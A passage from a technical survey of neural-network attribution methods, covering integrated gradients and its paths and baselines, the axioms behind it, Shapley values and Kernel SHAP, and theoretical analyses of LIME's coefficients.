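Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the features that matter. It beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. Many of these measures replace deleted features with averages or values drawn from the data, which is close to how expected gradients itself represents a missing feature.

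Sturmfels and colleagues had the same difficulty with images. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 images using different baselines, deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how far the score fell. Training-data and uniform-noise baselines did well, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the pixels were also deleted by blurring. They did not conclude which baseline is best, and they see each one as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

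The path can pass through unrealistic inputs even when the baseline is realistic. Sarpong and Commey note that a path from an all-zero baseline can begin far from the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Expected gradients uses real examples at both ends of the path, but for images, the points in between are two photographs laid over each other.

### Noise along the path

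Attribution maps for images often have bright specks scattered over the background. Miglani and colleagues found that much of the attribution comes from the saturated part of the path, even though integrated gradients was designed to capture gradients from before saturation. For 2,500 images, they split the path at the point where the score had made 90% of its total rise. On Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along on average. The rest of the path accounted for only a tenth of the rise, but the overall magnitude of its attributions was about 2.5 times that of the first part. On two other networks, the ratio was about 1.8.

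This can happen because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Over the flat stretch, large positive contributions from some pixels cancel large negative ones from others, so the total barely changes while the individual numbers grow. Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the path before the cut. To test this, they blanked out the highest-ranked pixels and, separately, the lowest-ranked ones, and measured the gap between the effects. The shortened path widened the gap by 11% to 17% on the three networks, but left a tenth of the score unexplained.

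Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace the noise to places where the gradient is large but points almost at right angles to the path. Moving along the path then hardly changes the score, but many irrelevant pixels still pick up attributions. Their alternative, guided integrated gradients, chooses its path as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
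2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest partial derivatives, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the input, and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

The attributions still sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, as they do for any path. But the path can move far from the straight line and produce strange images, so Kapishnikov and colleagues added optional anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path has to pass through.

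Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the fade with a path that starts from a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens it. This removes the need to choose a separate baseline. They argue that a good path should only remove information as it moves back from the input, whereas a fade towards random noise can add shapes that were never in the picture. In one example, where a network classified a container as "eggnog", only the blur path highlighted the container's label, while integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers that had no label as "water jug", which suggests that the label did matter.

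The blur path can also show at what level of detail a network recognises something. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge came while the image was still quite blurred, whereas for a Maltese dog it came near the end of the path, when fine details appeared.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared these methods by how well the attributions separated pixels inside human-drawn object regions from those outside. A score of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect. All the methods that need a baseline used a black image.

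| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur path | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided path, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided path, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The guided path did better on photographs, but without anchors it did worse than the edge detector on retina scans. The blur path made little difference except on Open Images, where standard integrated gradients scored below the edge detector.

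Agreement with human outlines measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a network may be using the background. A second test revealed only the highlighted regions to the network and measured how quickly its confidence recovered. Without anchors, the guided path did better than integrated gradients on ImageNet (0.516 against 0.499) but worse on Open Images (0.634 against 0.694). With 20 anchors, it did better on both (0.546 and 0.701).

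The cake example shows that attributions can be fragile when the path depends on the model. Suppose the baseline has no flour and a tenth of an egg. More egg would make no difference yet, so a guided path that moves one ingredient at a time adds the egg first, and the flour gets all the credit. If the baseline instead has no egg and a tenth of a cup of flour, the order reverses and the egg gets all the credit. The straight path's attributions change much less, from (0.86, 0.14) to (1, 0).

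The benefit of a new path also depends on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores on 500 ImageNet images for a test that adds and deletes highlighted pixels. With an all-zero baseline, the straight path scored 0.156 and the guided path 0.254, but with a blurred baseline the straight path was slightly ahead, at 0.304 to 0.288. Changing the baseline from all-zero to blurred improved the straight path's score more than switching to the guided path did. The paper's own method, which brings in coarse structure before fine detail, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with all three baselines it tested.

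All these repairs assume that the specks are a fault of the explanation. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly blame the noise on the method rather than the model. If a network responds to scattered background pixels, a cleaner map will be less faithful.

### Attribution inside a network

The same calculation works for hidden units, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines a unit's conductance as the attribution that flows through it. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that conductance equals a path method applied to the hidden layer. As the input moves along its straight line, each unit's value changes, often at an uneven rate. The method multiplies each small change in the unit by the gradient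 of the score with respect to that unit, then adds up the results. This form is easier to compute, and *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to search models that read a query and a document together.

Hidden-unit attributions depend on how the network is built. For amounts that are never negative, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with one unit holding x₂ and another holding ReLU(x₂ − x₁). As the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the first unit rises from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, so their attributions are +3 and −2. In a network that computes x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) instead, the two units have attributions of 1 and 0. Both networks give the same output for every input, and both attribute 1 to the egg and 0 to the flour.

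*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) extends the approach to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Because a layer outputs a vector for each token rather than a single score, layer-wise integrated gradients measures how far each output vector is from its value at the baseline and divides that distance among the input tokens.

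Suzuki and colleagues computed the contributions for the whole layer at once, then for its two steps separately, and combined the separate results. They compared the two calculations on 1,700 sentences in BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Changing the perceptron's baseline altered the average gap between the calculations by about 0.001 at most, while changing the attention baseline altered it by up to 0.025 among the best combinations. The smallest gap, 0.214, came from using the output token's own vector as the baseline for every token. This baseline automatically gives the token no credit for its own output, just as a black baseline gives none to black pixels, so they had to estimate that share separately when they wanted it.

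A small gap means that two uses of integrated gradients agree, but they could agree without either being faithful. In one example sentence, contributions came mostly from neighbouring tokens in the early layers and from the whole sentence in the last few. Suzuki and colleagues treat this as an illustration and leave larger language models to later work because of the cost.

### A flaw in a chemistry network

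Sundararajan and colleagues also used integrated gradients on networks that predict whether a molecule will act on a particular target, such as a protein. The input describes each atom and each pair of atoms, and the baseline sets all these descriptions to zero. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

In another of these networks, several atoms in a molecule had exactly the same attribution, although they were bonded to different atoms. A chemist would expect an atom's neighbours to affect its role. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond had to contribute identically, whatever they were bonded to.

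The architecture confirmed what the attributions had suggested, so this case does not have to be judged by whether the explanation looked sensible. It also depends less than most on the choice of baseline, because the clue was that the atoms had equal attributions, and any baseline that treated those atoms alike would also have given them equal attributions.

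## What the axioms behind integrated gradients prove

In the chemistry case, Sundararajan and colleagues could check the attributions against the network's architecture. Such a check is rarely possible, so they based their general case for integrated gradients on proofs. They listed axioms, or properties that an attribution method should have, and argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies them all. Other researchers later found gaps in the argument and closed them by adding axioms.

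### Why they did not rely on experiments

One common experiment deletes the pixels with the largest attributions, but the network's score may then fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which the network may have used.

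"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," which introduced integrated gradients, reports finding no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural test input. It therefore uses six axioms. These avoid the problem because they apply to every model and input, and a proof can show whether a method satisfies them.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
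| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Two loan applications differ only in income and get different scores, so income gets some credit |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero | The number of cakes doesn't depend on how much pepper the kitchen has, so pepper gets zero |
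| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output for every input get the same attributions | x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) both compute the number of cakes, so they get the same attributions |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions | Two models give a word 4 and 6, so the average of the models gives it 5 |
| Completeness | Attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline | The score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the attributions add up to 0.8 |
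| Symmetry | Interchangeable features get equal attributions if their values match in the input and also in the baseline | In a model that depends only on x1 + x2, both features go from 0 to 1, so they get equal credit |

Several popular methods fail at least one of these axioms. The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a) wherever the score has levelled off. LIME uses only the model's scores, so it satisfies implementation invariance, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it can fail sensitivity (a) if its altered copies of the input all get the same score.

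DeepLIFT, another method for neural networks, fails implementation invariance. At each unit, it replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give the same output for every input, which is max(0, x1 − 1 − x2) when the inputs are not negative. The first subtracts the 1 before applying a ReLU to x1, and the second subtracts it afterwards. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (2, −1) for the first and (1.5, −0.5) for the second.

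### From sharing costs to the straight line

The uniqueness argument has two steps. First, only path methods, or averages of them, satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. Second, the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

The first step is a theorem from economics about dividing a shared cost. Suppose several towns share a water system whose cost depends on how much water each town demands. The cost corresponds to a model's score, the demands to the features, and zero demand to the baseline. In 2004 Eric Friedman considered rules that divide the whole cost, charge nothing to a town whose demand never affects it, and add a town's charges when two costs are added. He proved that every such rule charges each town for the increases its own demand causes as the demands rise from zero to their final levels along some path, or averages such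 charges over several paths.

If all the demands grow in proportion, the path is a straight line, and economists call the resulting rule Aumann–Shapley pricing, after work Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Suppose two towns demand 1 and 3 units and the cost is the square of total demand, or 16. As the demands grow from zero, the cost of one more unit rises steadily from 0 to 8. It averages 4 per unit, so the towns pay 4 and 12. Sarpong and Commey give the general formula for these charges, which is the same as the formula for integrated gradients.

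*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the second step with the product x1·x2 and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of x1 is the area under the path, and the attribution of x2 is the area of the rest of the unit square. If the path follows the curve x2 = x1², the attributions are ⅓ and ⅔, even though the features are interchangeable and have equal values.

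A winding path could still cut the square in half, so the proof needs a function designed for the specific path. If one feature is ahead of the other on any stretch of the path, Sundararajan and colleagues construct a symmetric function that changes only during that stretch, where it behaves like a product. The slope of a product with respect to one factor equals the other factor, so the feature that is behind gets more credit, which violates symmetry.

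They acknowledged that this rules out other single paths but not averages over several paths. The Shapley value is such an average, and it also satisfies all six axioms.

### A path that doubles back

Friedman's theorem assumes smooth cost functions that never decrease when a demand grows, and rules that never charge a negative amount. These assumptions make sense for costs, but a network's score can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the theorem therefore does not apply to networks, and that the claim in the first step is false as stated.

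The theorem concerns monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with a path that doubles back. They use the product x1·x2, but the cake example gives the same numbers. Let the baseline be an empty kitchen and the input a kitchen with one egg and no flour, so there is no cake in either. Along the path, the cook borrows a cup of flour, adds the egg and then returns the flour. The number of cakes rises to 1 when the egg is added and falls to 0 when the flour is returned, so the egg gets an attribution of +1 and the flour gets −1.

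This method satisfies all four axioms in the first step. But extra flour never reduces the number of cakes, so no monotone path, or average of monotone paths, could give the flour an attribution of −1.

Adding repeated detours to the path can produce attributions of any size. For x1·x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the straight line gives ½ to each feature. Each clockwise lap around the unit square before following that line adds 1 to the first feature's attribution and subtracts 1 from the second's. A hundred laps would give 100.5 and −99.5 without violating any of the four axioms.

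Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such detours with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline to their input values. They prove that, for smooth functions, a method satisfies this axiom, linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods.

The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never decreases. It then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum and uses linearity to subtract the attributions of the added function. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the bends. The same axiom repairs two other uniqueness claims, including one in Xu and colleagues' paper on the blur path.

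It is still unknown whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths, even when paths that double back are included. Such paths are useful because a hidden unit's conductance is calculated along the path of the unit's value, which can rise and then fall.

### Symmetry does not force a straight line

The second step also has a gap. Lerma and Lucas observe that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features equal each other in both the input and the baseline. The cake example has one egg and three cups of flour, so the axiom does not restrict the path.

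One rule follows the straight line when the amounts are equal and otherwise adds the smaller amount first. It treats the two ingredients alike, never doubles back, and satisfies all six axioms as well as non-decreasing positivity. But at (1, 3) it adds the egg first and gives all the credit to the flour. Lerma and Lucas construct a comparable rule with curved paths. They still favour the straight line as the simplest choice unless there is a specific reason to use another.

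Kapishnikov and colleagues defend guided integrated gradients by proving a related fact, that interchangeable features get equal attributions if their values stay equal along the whole path. However, the method can violate linearity because its path depends on the model's gradients, so the path for a sum of two models may differ from the path for either one.

Integrated gradients is itself undefined when the kitchen has one egg and one cup of flour, because the straight line from the empty kitchen runs along the bend in min(x1, x2), where the partial derivatives do not exist. Software still returns numbers because it usually treats the slope of ReLU at its bend as 0. The flour then gets all the credit if the network computes the minimum as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), and the egg gets all of it if the network uses x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The computed attributions therefore violate both symmetry and implementation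 invariance.

Few real inputs lie exactly on such a line, but the attributions also jump when an input crosses it. The egg gets all the credit when there is slightly more flour than egg, and the flour gets it all when there is slightly less. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or max units, there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change as the input changes.

### Four sets of axioms that do single it out

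Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

| Distinctive condition | Meaning | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | Interchangeable features get equal credit, and a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves attributions unchanged | The method uses one monotone path |
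| Proportionality | If the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If the slope for one feature is never less than the slope for another, its attribution per unit of change is never less either | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) |
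| A rule for products of powers | With a zero baseline, x1 and x2 share the credit for (x1)^a × (x2)^b in the ratio a to b | Attributions for a smooth function are the limit of those for its polynomial approximations |

The first set closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If we measure flour in units of three cups, the kitchen with one egg and three cups becomes (1, 1). Symmetry requires a straight path to (1, 1), and invariance to units then requires a straight path in the original units too. The rule that adds the smaller amount first fails because the units determine which amount is smaller.

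Some of these conditions are easier to accept than others. A change of units should not affect an explanation. Proportionality makes sense for investors whose return depends only on the total they invest, since someone who puts in three times as much should get three times the payout. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems less natural for the features of a machine-learning model.

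Not every attribution method follows the rule for powers. For (x1)^100 × x2 at (2, 2), integrated gradients gives x1 a hundred times as much credit as x2, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the first division more equitable, but they doubt that any single attribution method is best, noting that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. They think the axioms that distinguish integrated gradients from other methods indicate when it is preferable.

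### The Shapley value

The Shapley value works with features that are either present or absent. Write v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present. If there are d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is what feature i adds to the score when the features in S are already present.

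For the cake, v is 1 if both ingredients are present and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives each ingredient ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that satisfies versions of completeness, symmetry, sensitivity (b) and linearity for present-or-absent features. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of some group of features is present and 0 otherwise, like the cake. Members of the group are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally, and all other features must get zero. Every v is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines the division for every other v.

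These axioms have much the same names as the ones for integrated gradients, but they lead to (½, ½), while integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The results differ because symmetry applies to different things in each case. If an ingredient can only be present or absent, the egg and the flour are interchangeable, and having three cups of flour makes no difference. Integrated gradients also uses partial amounts of both ingredients, and the egg is always the scarcer one.

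Sundararajan and colleagues regarded the choice between the two results as partly subjective, but they had practical objections to the Shapley value. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and evaluating even one ordering of them requires 10,000 runs of the model, far more than integrated gradients usually needs. The Shapley value also depends on the model's scores for mixtures of the input and the baseline, some of which may be very different from the training data.

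The result also depends on the definition of v. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but in the data the two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. At the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above average. Filling in missing features with values drawn from the data, regardless of the values of the features present, gives x1 the whole ½. Inferring missing features from those present gives each feature ¼, because x2 determines x1. Both calculations satisfy Shapley's axioms, although the second credits a feature the model never uses.

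### Making LIME return Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected the Shapley value to LIME. They considered all explanations that take the form of a linear model of present and absent components, as LIME's do, and required three properties:

- Local accuracy: the linear model's score for the original input equals the real score.
- Missingness: a component that is absent from the original input gets zero.
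- Consistency: if the model changes so that a component adds at least as much as before in every context, its attribution does not fall.

For a given way of representing missing components, only the Shapley value has all three properties. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee them. With equal weights, for instance, LIME's linear model gave the kitchen a score of ¾ instead of 1, so it didn't satisfy local accuracy.

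Lundberg and Lee then showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one removes the complexity penalty and uses a particular weight for each altered copy. With M components, of which k are switched on, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of M. The weight is infinite when all the components are on or all are off, so the linear model must match those two scores exactly. This method is called Kernel SHAP.

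In the cake example, matching the empty kitchen's score of 0 makes the regression's intercept 0, and matching the full kitchen's score of 1 makes the coefficients add up to 1. The two kitchens with a single ingredient both score 0 and have equal weights, so the regression comes closest to both scores by giving each ingredient a coefficient of ½.

LIME with equal weights also gave ½, but this matches the Shapley value only because there are two ingredients. If the cake also needed milk, equal weights would give each ingredient ¼, while Kernel SHAP would give each ⅓.

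As more components are switched off, LIME's weights fall steadily, while the Shapley weights fall and then rise. With ten components, the Shapley weight is 0.1 for a copy with either one component missing or only one left, but about 0.0014 for a copy with five left. Because a nearly empty input counts as much as a nearly complete one, the explanation is no longer local in LIME's sense.

The exact result requires every on/off combination, about a million for 20 components. In practice, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them, so its output is an estimate. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier methods to reach similar accuracy.

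### How far the axioms justify an attribution

The axioms ensure consistent bookkeeping relative to a baseline, which is useful for someone who needs to divide up a score.

An attribution method can satisfy the axioms without showing how the score will change if someone changes a feature. For the kitchen with one egg and three cups of flour, methods that satisfy the original six axioms can give the attributions (1, 0), (½, ½) or (0, 1), although removing the flour changes the score by the same amount in each case. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. That reading requires assumptions about how the data arose, and people rarely state them.

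Sundararajan and colleagues make a narrower claim. A strange attribution could come from the data, the network or the attribution method, and they argue that their axioms rule out the method as the cause. This is true for some faults. When DeepLIFT gives different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, only the method can be responsible, and the axioms rule out that fault in integrated gradients.

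But the path and baseline are also part of the method, and the original axioms allow several choices. Image maps can satisfy every axiom and still contain the specks that the saturated part of the path adds. Salek and Enguehard (2025) argue in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* that straight paths can produce flawed attributions. They instead use geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space.

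Implementation invariance also limits what integrated gradients can explain. Two networks can produce the same outputs for every input through different internal computations, and the method must give both the same explanation. Its input attributions can therefore be faithful to the function a network computes, but they cannot show how the network computes it.

Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give such proofs. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) review the theory in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* and favour methods with strong axiomatic support, above all the Shapley value, partly because experiments on faithfulness often contradict each other. They also acknowledge that the known principles are necessary but not sufficient. Violating a principle is good evidence against a method, but a method can satisfy them all and still give a misleading explanation.

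One analysis splits a model's output into the effects of single features and the effects of interactions between features. It requires an attribution method to distribute each effect completely, and only among the features involved. Six of the 14 methods examined meet both requirements, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Removing features one at a time does not, because it assigns the full effect of an interaction to every feature involved.

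Deng and colleagues assume that there is only one faithful attribution, and suggest that when methods disagree, some of them must be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption and say that asking which method is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. The example of (x1)^100 × x2 supports their view. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both pass the interaction test, but integrated gradients divides the credit 100 to 1 between x1 and x2, while the Shapley value divides it equally.

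## What has been proved about LIME's output

Integrated gradients has uniqueness theorems, whereas LIME has one only if it uses Kernel SHAP's weights. But LIME's coefficients follow from a formula, so researchers can calculate them for a given model. Garreau and von Luxburg first did this for tabular data in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), and Garreau later worked with Dina Mardaoui on text and images.

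### Letting the number of samples grow

LIME's altered copies are random, so its coefficients vary from run to run, but they converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. This happens because LIME fits its linear model (the surrogate) by weighted least squares, and the solution depends only on certain averages over the copies. With enough copies, each average is close to its expected value, which one can work out by hand if the original model is simple.

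These proofs cover models that people already know how to explain, such as linear models and small decision trees. In a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg ask how anyone could trust a method on a deep network if it fails on a linear model. A proof that LIME fails on an easy model is therefore strong evidence against it, but a proof that it succeeds is much weaker evidence in its favor, because a deep network has nonlinearities and interactions that the easy model lacks.

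The second paper covers the default software for tables, except for the selection of a few components and the ridge penalty, which has almost no effect at the default settings. It also gives a number of samples that guarantees a result close to the limit. For a table with ten columns, four bins per column, scores between 0 and 1 and the default kernel width, the theorem requires more than 10²⁰ altered rows to be within 0.1 of the limit with 95% probability, while the software makes 5,000. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, 5,000 rows were enough to match the formula closely, so the number in the theorem is far too high to be useful for choosing a sample size.

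For tables, the formula for the limit reduces to a difference between two averages:

βⱼ = (average score when feature j is in the input's bin) − (average score when it is in another bin)

Both averages cover the altered rows and use the kernel's weights. Much of what LIME does well or badly on tabular data follows from this difference.

### Linear models and unused features

If the model is linear and aⱼ is its slope for feature j, the formula becomes

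βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the bin − average of xⱼ outside it)

Each coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope, which for a linear model is the gradient. A feature with a slope of zero gets a coefficient of zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME assigns zero attribution to features the model doesn't use, for any model with bounded scores, linear or not. The proof relies on LIME sampling each feature independently. This can produce impossible combinations of feature values, but it also prevents an unused feature from getting a nonzero attribution because it is correlated with one the model uses.

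But the bracket in the formula differs from feature to feature, so features with slopes of equal size can get very unequal coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of which the model ignores. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients settled at about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, with the other eight around zero. LIME identified the right two features and their signs, but it made x₁ look almost three times as important as x₂. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

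### How a feature can disappear

Reducing the kernel width to 0.53 brought the coefficient for x₂ to zero but not the coefficient for x₁, so the kernel was not simply too narrow for LIME to work.

Their first paper used a simplified LIME, in which the altered values of each feature follow a normal distribution and the weights depend on the actual distance from the input. Weighting moves the centre of that distribution to a point between the data's average and the input's own value. The centre stays near the average when the kernel is wide and moves towards the input as the kernel narrows. If the centre is exactly at the midpoint of the input's bin, the values inside the bin have the same average as the values outside. This makes the bracket zero, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is.

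This happens when the kernel width σ satisfies

σ² = s² × (xⱼ − m) / (m − μ)

where μ and s are the data's average and standard deviation and m is the midpoint of the bin. Such a width exists whenever the midpoint lies between the data's average and the input. For example, if a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one of its quartile bins runs from 0 to 0.67. An input at 0.5 loses this feature at a width of about 0.69. At narrower widths the bracket is negative, so a feature that raises the score gets a negative coefficient.

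The default software avoids this failure. Its weights depend only on how many of a sample's features fall outside the input's bins, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that the kernel width then has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model, though the number of bins does. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input's bin has an average of 2.5 and the other three have an average of −0.83, so the coefficient is the slope times the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the input's bin and the other four both have an average of 0, so the coefficient is zero for any slope. In an experiment with ten such features, changing from four bins to five took every coefficient to nearly zero for the same model and input.

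With the default weights, the kernel width matters only if features interact, as the egg and the flour do. If they do, changing the width can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this for a smooth regression model trained on wine data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in the width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit records. The proofs give no rule for choosing the width. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a large width, which keeps the coefficients stable but makes the explanation less local.

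Very narrow kernels cause a different problem, which appears only if the analysis keeps the ridge penalty. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that when nearly all the weights are tiny, the penalty outweighs the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. With the paper's kernel at a width of 0.25, an image with half of its 20 superpixels switched off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The cosine kernel described earlier would give it a weight of 0.50, so the result does not apply to that kernel at the same width.

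Tan and colleagues remedy this by drawing copies in proportion to their weights, instead of drawing them evenly and then discounting most of them. Both methods approach the same limit. In their proofs, the number of copies that suffices grows exponentially with the number of superpixels for ordinary LIME, but only as the fifth power of that number for their version. Fewer copies might also be enough, so the proofs alone do not establish that ordinary LIME needs more copies than their version.

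### Why the surrogate misses the input's own score

The surrogate can be inaccurate even at the input it explains. For a linear model, the formulas show that the surrogate's score at that input equals the model's score at a different point, the average of the altered rows that fall in the same bins as the input. Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and the altered incomes in the bin from $40,000 to $65,000 average $52,000. For an applicant who earns $64,000, income makes the surrogate's score 0.12 too low. Errors on other features could cancel this one, but in general they do not, and taking more samples does not reduce the error. For nonlinear models, the error can be larger, because the surrogate gives the same score to every input in the same bins.

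*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) finds that LIME's surrogate systematically misses the model's score at the input even when the features are already yes-or-no and so need no bins. Least squares treats the input as one point among many, and will fit it less accurately if that improves the fit elsewhere, as happened for the cake with equal weights.

Koriche and colleagues therefore require the surrogate to match the model exactly at the input and to use at most k features. They judge it by its relevance error, which measures how far the model's score for the original input differs from its scores for all the inputs to which the surrogate gives the same score as the original. If an explanation of a loan approval has a relevance error of 0.02, the model refused 2% of the applicants that the explanation treats as equivalent.

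They minimise the ordinary fitting error because finding the surrogate with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks. They prove that the relevance error is then at most (1 + e^(−c))^k times the fitting error, where k is the number of features and c measures how tightly the samples cluster around the input. With five features, the factor is 32 if the samples are spread evenly and under 2 if c is 2. In their experiments on classification and regression, both of their algorithms had lower relevance error than LIME, though LIME sometimes had lower fitting error. They designed their algorithms to reduce relevance error, which LIME never aimed to do, but the exact match at the input is an improvement by any measure that takes into account the prediction being explained.

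### Artefacts on tree-based models

A decision tree divides the space of inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same score. LIME's limit coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' limit coefficients, so one can study a tree, or a random forest, one box at a time.

Suppose a model has two features, each split into four equally common bins. It scores an input 1 if both features fall in particular bins, which together form a box, and 0 otherwise. For an input inside the box, LIME's default settings give each feature a coefficient of 0.34. A second input shares the box's bin for the first feature but lies at the far end of the range for the second. The model scores it 0, and no small change to the input would alter that score. LIME still gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.22, about two thirds of its value inside the box, and gives the second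 −0.11.

This happens because some altered rows land in the distant box, which they can do only if the first feature is in the right bin. The kernel barely discounts these rows because it depends on how many features changed bins, not how far they moved. Garreau and von Luxburg regard such coefficients as artefacts and suggest that weights based on actual distance might reduce them. They expect the effect to be weaker in tables with many columns, where an input is less likely to line up with a distant box.

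The 0.22 is a correct difference between averages, since rows that keep the first feature in its bin score higher, but it misleads a reader who takes it as a description of the model near the input. *Regional Explanations* gives a similar example, in which LIME gives a feature a non-zero coefficient even though the model does not use that feature in the region around certain inputs. The theorem about unused features does not rule this out, because it covers only features that the model uses nowhere.

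### Images and text

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui find that with a very wide kernel the limit coefficient of superpixel j is

βⱼ = 2 × (average score when superpixel j is on − average score over all altered images)

Each superpixel is on in half of the altered images, so this equals the average score with the superpixel on minus the average score with it off. The result for tables is the same kind of difference.

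They apply the formula to a detector that scores 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the replacement colour. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, which is the ideal answer. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), because switching one of them on changes the score only when the other p − 1 are on too. Each coefficient is therefore about ½ for two superpixels, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape, and about 1/16 for five.

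LIME picks out the right superpixels in these cases, but their coefficients add up to a smaller share of the score as p grows. With five superpixels, the total is 5/16 of the score. With ten, only about one of the 1,000 images LIME generates by default would show the whole shape, so LIME would have almost nothing to fit.

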